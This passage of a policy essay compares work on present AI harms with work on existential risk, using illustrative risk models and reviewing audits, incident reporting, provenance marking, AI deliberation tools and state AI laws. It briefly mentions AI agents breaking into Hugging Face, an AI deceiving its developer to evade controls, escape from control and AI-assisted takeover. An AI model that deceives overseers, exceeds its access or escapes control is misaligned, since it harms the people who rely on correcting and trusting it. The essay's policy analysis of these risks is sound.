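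All the experts could also name their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 27 per cent. The loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous capabilities at just under 22 per cent, slightly behind concentration of power and deliberate disinformation. Several of these harms are said to weaken the capacity to respond to existential risk. Many experts seem to worry most about dangers that neither side's slogans describe very well, ones more serious than biased software but less serious than human extinction.

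### Does the dispute itself do damage?

People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction may fail to support each other even when they want similar rules. Richards and colleagues note that leading AI ethics researchers did not sign the extinction statement or the Future of Life Institute's earlier letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Suppose a bill required independent auditors to test new AI systems both for discrimination and for signs that they could escape control. Both sides would have reason to support it. But if each has spent years calling the other's concern a distraction, a company opposing the bill can quote them against each other.

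The tone of the argument makes this easier. When Hoes announced her findings, she described existential risk as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result but called her wording "beyond obnoxious".

It is harder to show that the dispute has stopped any law from passing. Roytburg and Miller say it has split policy, citing the International AI Safety Report, which they think largely neglects bias. But Saeri and colleagues describe the report as covering threats ranging from algorithmic bias to loss of control. Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers together, which is weak evidence of who supports the same bill.

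There is better evidence that the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research keeps useful findings from the people who need them. Silva found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training AI to behave well, harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety measures, but researchers presented them as ethics problems. Safety researchers who ignore that work may miss early signs that their methods don't do what they intended. Similarly, ethics researchers who assume that every extinction warning is hype might dismiss a genuine one.

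Ending the argument between safety and ethics researchers could also do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that groups can cooperate politely by dividing up the work, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment, but that neither then handles the problems that belong to both. They also think confrontation can be useful when it reveals whose evidence people take seriously. None of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's sample named Black communities in its abstract, and safety researchers would have had little reason to notice this omission if the two sides had agreed to leave race to the ethics conferences.

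## How should effort be divided between the two?

Someone who accepts premises (1) to (3) still has to decide how to divide a limited budget. According to claim (5), the argument justifies moving effort towards reducing intermediate harms, but that depends on how much existential risk each kind of work removes for the same cost.

### How large is a risk factor?

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a risk factor by how much existential risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its lowest. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, this is

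P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its lowest level),

where the vertical bar means "given". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes, quotes his estimates for war between great powers. He puts existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight. The risk would fall from about 16.7 per cent to 15, so war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. Ord considers that more than most of the specific dangers in his book, though he says it is impossible to be precise.

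A similar estimate for the damage AI does to response capacity would be harder to make. It would have to separate the effect of the damage from the effects of other factors, because futures with healthy public debate probably also have better governments. Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a likely risk factor, but a stagnant economy might also build dangerous AI more slowly.

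The contributions of different factors also can't be added up. If a catastrophe had a 4 per cent chance and required both an AI race and widespread distrust of warnings, ending either would remove the whole risk. Each factor would therefore count for 4 percentage points on Ord's measure, making a total of 8, twice the actual risk.

The main limitation for claim (5) is that the measure gives the value of removing a factor entirely, but a foundation needs to know what its next million dollars would achieve.

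### A model with two numbers

Let *h* be the chance that a danger arises and *f* the chance that the response to it fails. The existential risk from that danger is then *h* × *f*. The figures below are illustrative.

If *h* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.50, the risk is 10 per cent. Direct work that cuts *h* by a tenth, to 0.18, lowers the risk to 9 per cent.

Capacity work may affect only part of *f*. Suppose that 40 per cent of *f*, or 0.20, depends on public capacity, such as voters' ability to recognise a real warning, and the rest depends on a few officials and laboratories. Cutting the public part by a tenth would then lower *f* to 0.48 and the risk to 9.6 per cent, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

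By Ord's measure, the lack of public capacity contributes 4 points, because removing it would lower *f* to 0.30 and the risk to 6 per cent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1 point from direct work, because it assumes solving one problem completely, while the 1 point comes from solving a tenth of another.

Capacity work has an advantage if several dangers share a weakness. Suppose an engineered pandemic has an *h* of 0.10 and the same *f*. The same capacity work saves another 0.2 points, or about 0.6 in total (slightly less if both dangers could strike), while direct work on AI does nothing about the pandemic. Capacity work would now be the better use of money if it cost less than 60 per cent as much as the direct work.

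A foundation can't buy public capacity directly, though. It has to work on a particular harm, which adds another causal step. If AI disinformation causes a quarter of the public part of *f*, a project that cuts disinformation by a tenth lowers *f* by only 0.005. Across both dangers, it saves 0.15 points, so to be better value it would have to cost less than 15 per cent as much as the direct work. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that disinformation weakens the response at all, the expected saving halves again.

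### Which assumptions reverse the ranking?

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the version with two dangers. The savings are in percentage points, and both kinds of work cost the same.

| What changes | Direct work saves | Capacity work saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Only AI depends on this *f* | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A tenth of *f* depends on public capacity | 1.0 | 0.15 |
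| All of *f* depends on public capacity | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Direct work cuts *h* by a twentieth, not a tenth | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Capacity work also cuts *h* for AI by a twentieth | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The share of *f* that depends on the public matters most. It might be a tenth or less for extinction, because a few officials could perhaps prevent that by themselves, and much higher for lock-in. The same project could therefore be a poor way to prevent extinction but a good way to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

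The last row matters because a well-informed legislature might stop a company from building a dangerous system. The model separates the two kinds of work too sharply here. Alignment research can also lower *f*, for example by giving officials a reliable way to shut down an escaped system.

Success at one kind of work also makes the other less valuable. If direct work halved *h* for AI to 0.10, the same capacity work would reduce AI risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.4. The world as a whole should therefore probably do some of both. A small charity doesn't need to split its budget, and according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord thinks individuals and small groups usually do best by concentrating on one risk.

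### Targeted and broad work

Philosophers discussed a similar choice before anyone applied it to AI's intermediate harms. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished between targeted and broad attempts to improve the long-term future. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect, while broad ones rely on benefits that spread in ways nobody can foresee. *Planning For A Distant Future* (2018), a blog post that repeats some of his examples, puts technical research on friendly AI and campaigns for nuclear disarmament among the most targeted, whereas better schools would be much broader.

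In a talk later that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead asked whether it is better to focus on "specific pivotal challenges" or on humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. This is close to the choice between direct work and capacity work, but not identical, because some capacity work is highly targeted, such as training twenty inspectors to find hidden data centres.

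The EA Forum's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* points out that interventions differ in how many steps lead to the intended effect and in how many separate paths lead there. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of working. An alignment technique that needs two steps, discovery by researchers and adoption by developers, has a 64 per cent chance of success, while a media reform that needs five steps has a 33 per cent chance. If three independent five-step paths led from the reform to a safer world, the chance that at least one worked would be 70 per cent. But if all three began with the same step, such as a vote in parliament, that chance would fall to about 64 per cent, no better than the alignment technique.

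According to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, the best-known argument for broad work is its historical record, which several authors pointed to independently at around the same time. People who spread literacy in 1800 helped their descendants deal with dangers they themselves had never heard of. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a related point decades before Beckstead, when he asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

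This record partly reflects what people in the past could foresee. Nobody in 1800 could have worked on preventing nuclear war, but people today can study how an AI system might escape control. Targeted work on known dangers has also succeeded, as with the Montreal Protocol. The historical argument is therefore stronger for dangers nobody has identified yet than for misaligned AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason for broad work. They trace catastrophic AI risks to malicious use, competitive races, careless organisations and rogue AI. A race can push companies to deploy unsafe systems and armies to hand control to AI, so slowing it would reduce several risks at once. They propose broad remedies for the race, including safety regulation and international coordination, and some narrower measures against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to the most dangerous models.

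That is a good argument for working on the race, but it doesn't apply to every intermediate harm. Reducing bias in lending software could help borrowers a great deal, but it would do little to slow a race between states.

### How much time is left?

80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, but far from guaranteed, that AGI will arrive within the next decade. If it does, reforms that take a generation will come too late. In the model with two dangers, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangers arrive before capacity work has any effect, the expected saving from that work falls from 0.6 points to 0.3.

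Short timelines don't always favour direct work, because some alignment research could take decades, while a government could train a few inspectors within a year. Short timelines also strengthen the case for preventing damage rather than repairing it, because a regulator that lost its reputation in months might need years to restore it.

Having more time strengthens the case for capacity work because slow reforms can then take effect. These reforms may also be useful whatever kind of AI turns out to be dangerous, whereas a technique for controlling today's models might not work on very different systems. According to the same discussion notes, Ord also thinks the difficulty of predicting the distant future favours "knowledge and capacity building, over direct work".

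But capacity can also disappear while people wait. A new government can dismiss the experts its predecessor hired. If an institution lost 10 per cent of its capacity each year, only about 12 per cent would remain after twenty years, while a published research result would still be available. Long timelines therefore strengthen the case for building capacity that lasts or that someone will keep funding.

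### What can wait for better AI?

Later AI systems might do some of this work better than people can. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider the tempting plan of aligning superintelligence and then letting it solve everything else. If the plan worked, nobody would need to fight disinformation for the sake of the far future, because an aligned superintelligence could repair public debate later.

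MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery far faster, spending more now on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for altering people's preferences to come so late that preparing now has limited value, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

The plan fails if a harm arrives before AI can help with it. AI might disrupt a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption. A group might also use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence built there later would work for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of takeover to become a danger earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because AI helped by powerful people needs less ability to succeed.

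Some opportunities for cooperation also disappear early. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all. Once one side had won, it would no longer have a reason to share. Such an agreement requires trust beforehand, so an AI incident that damages relations between the two governments could do more harm today than after the race is over.

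By these standards, the case for acting early is strong for damage to shared knowledge and the concentration of power, but weaker for job losses. A government can increase unemployment payments within months, so it could delay part of its response until it knows how many jobs AI has replaced, although retraining and new tax systems take longer.

Even an aligned superintelligence could help only if people used its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that political leaders will be slow to trust AI advisers, or will accept only the advice they like. A society that had learned to distrust every source might ignore a correct warning from the AI it was counting on. Leaving problems to later AI therefore also depends on response capacity.

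### Neglected and tractable problems

An extra person usually achieves more in a small field, where valuable tasks are still undone. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important AI challenges, far fewer than work on climate change. If each doubling of a field achieves the same amount, as is commonly assumed, and the problems are equally large and tractable, one more person achieves a hundred times as much in a field of 3,000 as in a field of 300,000.

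This is a serious problem for claim (5), because millions of people already work on education, unemployment and the news. But the size of those fields doesn't count against all capacity work, since probably very few people are working out how inspectors could verify a halt to AI training. Some of them may already be among the few thousand people 80,000 Hours counts.

Ord suggests that the world allocate resources to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. If one danger contributed 10 percentage points and another 5, the first would get two-thirds of the resources. The rule is harder to apply to response capacity, because its contribution overlaps with those of the dangers. The rule also describes the ideal total allocation, so a donor deciding where to give next has to work out which problem receives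 less than its share.

*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate how tractable each risk is, although he admits that this is crucial. The same objection applies to this comparison. Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to cut *h* by a tenth, or how much a successful campaign against disinformation changes *f*. Researchers can at least test whether a regulator recognises more genuine warnings after training. That would be useful, but a project with measurable results could still have almost no effect on the risk of extinction.

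### Suspicious convergence

People who have spent years fighting disinformation may welcome the claim that their work is also the best way to prevent extinction. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about choosing between good causes, calls this kind of claim "suspicious convergence". In his example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener says she cares about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

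Lewis argues that the best option for one aim is seldom the best for another, even when the aims are related. A fast serve helps a tennis player, but the fastest servers are not the best players. If someone ranked a hundred projects by how much they reduced present harms and again by how much they reduced existential risk, and the rankings were unrelated, there would be a 1 per cent chance that the same project came first in both. A correlation would raise the chance, but the best projects for each aim often differ in design. A campaign to prevent as much AI fraud as possible might focus on pensioners, while one to protect an AI treaty would focus on officials and inspectors.

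A biased person can still be right, as Lewis acknowledges, so his objection is a reason to look more closely at the claim. One useful test is whether accepting the argument about existential risk changed anyone's plans. If a group now fights fakes mainly to protect response capacity, it should probably spend less on countering celebrity scams and more on countering forged evidence about AI accidents. If its programme hasn't changed, the group probably chose it for other reasons.

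This objection applies only to (5), because (4) doesn't need the convergence. Lewis himself expects that the best work for one good cause will often be fairly good for others. Convergence is also less surprising when both benefits come from the same improvement. For example, an agency that gets better at spotting forged documents protects consumers now, and the same skill would help to enforce a treaty later.

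So (5) fails as a general recommendation to move effort towards intermediate harms. It can still hold for particular capacity work chosen for its effect on existential risk, especially if the work is neglected, needs few resources, can start helping soon, and protects against several dangers.

### If present people matter for their own sake

Reducing existential risk doesn't have to be the only aim. Suppose two projects cost the same. The first is direct work that cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 lives on average. The second fixes unsafe medical AI, which saves 500 lives for certain. It also improves a regulator, which cuts extinction risk by a fifth as much as the first project does and so saves another 160 lives on average, for a total of 660.

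Someone who counted only people alive today would choose the direct work, which would save 800 expected lives to the medical project's 660. But estimates of tiny changes in extinction risk are very uncertain. If both projects reduced the risk by only half as much as estimated, the medical project would save more, 580 to 400. Someone who gave heavy weight to future generations would choose the direct work in either case, because those generations' survival would count for far more than the 500 lives the medical project would save now.

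It is also uncertain how many actions substantially affect the far future. Longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a modest version of this view from one on which there are many ways to improve the far future, and many will remain even after people invest heavily in the best ones. They don't firmly conclude which version is more plausible. If there are only a few ways to improve the far future, most projects on present harms will barely affect it, and people should choose among those projects by how much they help now.

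Some people would not compare the two projects by counting lives. They might think that if an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has a claim to justice, however likely extinction is. They could reserve a fixed share of their budget for reducing present harms and choose the best project for each aim separately. They would then not need to claim that their work on lending was also the best way to prevent extinction.

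Splitting the budget between two separate projects can also achieve more than spending it on one project that tries to serve both aims. Suppose that spending the whole budget on existential risk would score 10 for reducing that risk and 1 for helping people now, and that spending it all on present harms would reverse those scores. If the scores rise in proportion to spending, half the budget on each gives 5.5 for both aims. A single combined project would have to score more than 5.5 on each to be clearly better.

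## Which measures serve both aims, and where do they conflict?

Some measures might do well enough on both aims to be better than two separate projects. The table lists five candidates.

| Measure | Present harm it reduces | Step of response capacity it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI developers | Accidents and misuse that a company overlooks or plays down | Recognising the danger, and keeping to an agreement |
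| Incident reporting | Repeats of earlier accidents | Recognising the danger |
| Provenance marking of AI-made content | Fakes, and false claims that real evidence is fake | Recognising the danger |
| AI tools for group deliberation | Political division | Agreeing on a response |
| Preparation for AI's effects | Damage from cyberattacks, fraud or job losses | Carrying out a response |

### Independent audits

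An outside auditor examines a developer's documents, tests and internal controls. This gives governments a second opinion on the company's claims. Auditors could also check whether a company had stopped training a dangerous system.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them from 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor can see unredacted documents, its fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. New York requires only one audit, once a developer is large enough, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers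 of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but allows their own staff to do the testing.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows the safety plan it wrote, so a company with a weak plan could pass. In November, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set the minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). California has passed laws creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify safety, but the November proposals are not yet law.

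Audits have found bias in facial recognition, as Brauner and Chan mention, and outside evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026. But an audit's reliability depends a lot on who picks the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois still lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

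### Incident reporting

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The United States later set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses.

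AI incident laws mostly leave out near misses. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The act lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth is an AI system deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in would probably count only if the agents also deceived OpenAI in this way. A rule like this would not have required the United crew to report anything.

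The EU's AI Act also ties reporting to harm, but its definition is broader and includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single reporting system could therefore cover both a discriminatory algorithm and an AI that escaped control.

Requiring companies to report every near miss could overwhelm a small agency. Illinois partly guards against this by letting officials choose which of the public's reports to review, though they must review developers' reports.

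It is harder to decide how secret the reports should be. Illinois exempts them from freedom of information requests, though from 2029 the public will get an anonymised annual summary. Companies may be more candid if their reports stay private, but a warning that only a few officials have read can't persuade voters or a rival state. The act lets the state pass reports to the federal government, which could give American officials information to send through the new incident channel with China.

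### Provenance marking

Provenance marking shows where a recording or image came from. AI developers can put a hidden mark in their systems' output, and camera makers can attach a digital signature to genuine photographs. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act generally requires developers to mark AI-made content in a form computers can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market.

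In the earlier example of ten genuine recordings and ninety fakes, any one recording has a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. If marks expose 80 per cent of the fakes, 18 unmarked fakes remain, and an unmarked recording has a 36 per cent chance of being genuine. If five of the genuine recordings also carry a camera's signature, people can trust those five, but the chance for a recording with neither a mark nor a signature falls to 22 per cent. People might then be less likely to believe an engineer who secretly recorded a dangerous test on an old phone that adds no signature.

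Marks are also easy to lose, for example when someone films a screen, and a propagandist can use a model that doesn't add them. Even a perfect system might not change many minds if most people judge recordings by their own politics, as they did with the fake of General al-Burhan. Marking therefore seems most useful to people whose job is to check evidence. If inspectors signed their reports, both governments in an AI agreement could confirm that nobody had altered them, whatever the public believed.

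### AI tools for group deliberation

Citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of people discusses a public question, are slow and expensive. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether AI could do part of the work. Their "Habermas Machine" is designed to write a statement that a whole group can endorse. The experiments had 5,734 British participants in total.

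Members of small groups, usually of five, first wrote their opinions privately on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing and received revised versions.

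In one experiment with 75 groups, one member of each group also acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus by writing statements the others preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

The process also increased agreement within groups. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in 25 changing sides. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, the score did not change.

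Mediation itself, rather than anything special about AI, may explain why opinions converged, because they converged similarly in rounds where participants preferred the human's statement. AI would still have the advantage of working in seconds and perhaps serving far more people. It also did not simply side with the majority, since dissenters made up 29 per cent of members on average but their views received a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements.

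Tessler and colleagues then held an online assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

The results are encouraging, but the system doesn't check facts, so a group that believed a fake accident report could unanimously endorse a statement based on it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. This matters for AI risk because the only person who refuses to agree may be the one who has noticed the danger. The participants also didn't have to give anything up, whereas developers and governments would if they agreed to stop training AI.

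Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should summarise what large numbers of people say, keep their discussions civil and help them reflect, but should not reach conclusions for them. They prefer systems that find agreement in people's own statements to systems like the Habermas Machine, which write the agreement themselves. They warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, and that chatbots which flatter users can make their opinions more extreme. They acknowledge that the evidence shows AI tools can work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably in general use.

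An experiment with 1,173 Americans tested the first of these uses, reflection (Li, Qian and colleagues, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026). Before a group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes answering an AI's questions about their reasoning, while others watched an unrelated video. A group that had talked to the AI would have a better discussion than a video group about 59 per cent of the time. The same AI model asked the questions and graded the discussions, though checks by people and another model supported its grades.

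California already consults residents through a digital platform called Engaged California. In a pilot after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, more than 900 people discussed 19 options for recovery, according to *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*. The programme then asked people across the state about AI. The ideas with the most support included holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause and setting rules for safe use (Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). The experts' recommendations that followed in November were similar, but this doesn't show that the consultation influenced them.

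### Preparing for AI's effects

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them will become harder as training gets cheaper. It cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Society therefore also needs to limit the damage from AI that is already widely available.

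They divide such adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments could avoid some attacks by working together to find and prosecute the people planning them. Defenders could use AI to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. If an attack succeeded, backup power would keep hospitals running, and a city that had rehearsed restarting its grid would recover sooner.

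Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, a definition close to that of response capacity. Preparation can protect that capacity directly. For example, if preparation makes a cyberattack less damaging, fewer of a government's experts have to deal with it.

Past adaptation gives some reason for optimism, since pedestrian deaths and smoking in Britain both fell. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades, even after the harm was widely known. They do not estimate how well their suggestions for AI would work. No single law covers this kind of preparation, but some existing rules help. For example, the EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to plan for backups and recovery after a cyberattack.

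Remedies are no use after extinction, but Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, where one remedy might be removing a harmful AI system as head of a company, much as governments break up monopolies. People would have to do this while they still had the power to.

### Open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. Bernardi and colleagues say publishing weights can spread decision-making power, weaken monopolies and help outsiders examine the model. But users can cheaply remove many safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. People have already used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

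Open weights make the agreement needed to prevent extinction (1b) harder to achieve, because a promise by a few developers means little if thousands of people have the dangerous model. They may help with (1c), because citizens and journalists with capable AI are harder to dominate. But this benefit is easy to exaggerate, because a newspaper with the weights and ten chips can't compete with a government that has a million.

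As a partial compromise, developers could release models in stages, giving auditors and defenders access first and publishing the weights only once defences have caught up. Until then, a few organisations would still control the most powerful models.

### Powers a later government could abuse

A ministry that can order websites to delete false reports of AI accidents can also use that power to suppress news of a coup. Requiring people to prove they are human before opening a social media account would stop some bots, but it could also help the police identify a government's critics.

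Narrower rules carry less of this risk. In early 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that a campaign had sent a Californian air-quality board 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas appliances, through a company that sells AI-powered campaign tools. At least three people said they hadn't sent the comments in their names, though the company denied using AI in this campaign. Legislators responded with a bill that bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency (Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). The bill protects public consultation without letting officials decide which opinions are true.

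Even an honest consultation can give someone too much power. *Agora* (2026) mentions the worry that using AI to summarise public opinion concentrates the power to interpret it. If 10,000 people comment and a minister reads only the summary, whoever controls the AI can change what the public seems to want. Publishing the original comments would at least let others check the summary against them.

Central control of AI itself is the hardest case. If only two or three projects could train advanced systems, inspectors would have fewer places to visit and governments fewer parties to bring into an agreement. But the people running those projects would also be best placed to impose lock-in. The Californian experts want the state to be able to order the immediate shutdown of dangerous models and to limit how much AI is used to design its successors. Both powers could help prevent extinction, but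 a government that could shut down every model except its own would have a large advantage over its opponents.

Courts could review such orders within days, and the power could expire unless legislators renewed it. The rules would also have to apply to governments. The Illinois General Assembly excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state can't easily regulate federal agencies, so it may have little choice, but the exclusion leaves out one of the few organisations that could impose a permanent dictatorship.

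Brauner and Chan suggest that governments monitor large uses of computing power. That seems safer than monitoring what citizens say, because it means watching a small number of data centres. But it reveals nothing about what a government does in its own data centres unless someone outside the government can inspect them.

### Rules that fit only one kind of harm

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Auditors applying this definition have no reason to look for biased lending or the slow loss of public trust, so the law wouldn't address most of the accumulating harms that worry Kasirzadeh. A law against biased lending, in turn, wouldn't require anyone to test whether a system could escape control.

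Thresholds can also become outdated. Suppose building a model with a certain dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve that number every year. The Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ covers the first model with the capability, but two years later someone could build an equally dangerous one with half the threshold. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting an agency update the threshold, or by basing it on what a model can do.

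Passing a separate law for each kind of harm takes political effort, but American states seem able to pass many. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 145 became law. Enforcing these laws may be harder than passing them, because every new law needs officials who understand AI. If the same auditors tested for both discrimination and loss of control, a state could make better use of the few experts it has.

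### What helps even if the argument is wrong?

Incident reporting and preparation would be worth having even if extinction and lock-in were too unlikely to matter, or if response capacity hardly affected them. Engineers could learn from each other's accidents, and a hospital's backup power would work in a storm as well as after a cyberattack. Audits would probably help too, because an accident that killed 60 people would be terrible even if it never threatened humanity. Audits would help more if they also covered discrimination.

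The case for provenance marking is more modest, and is strongest for official documents and news photographs. Deliberation tools could help with decisions about housing or pensions, but the evidence so far supports more trials rather than a large programme.

An emergency power to shut down every advanced model could do great damage if misused, and so could a rule that lets only a few approved projects build such models. If AI posed no existential danger, the other benefits of these measures would probably not justify that risk.
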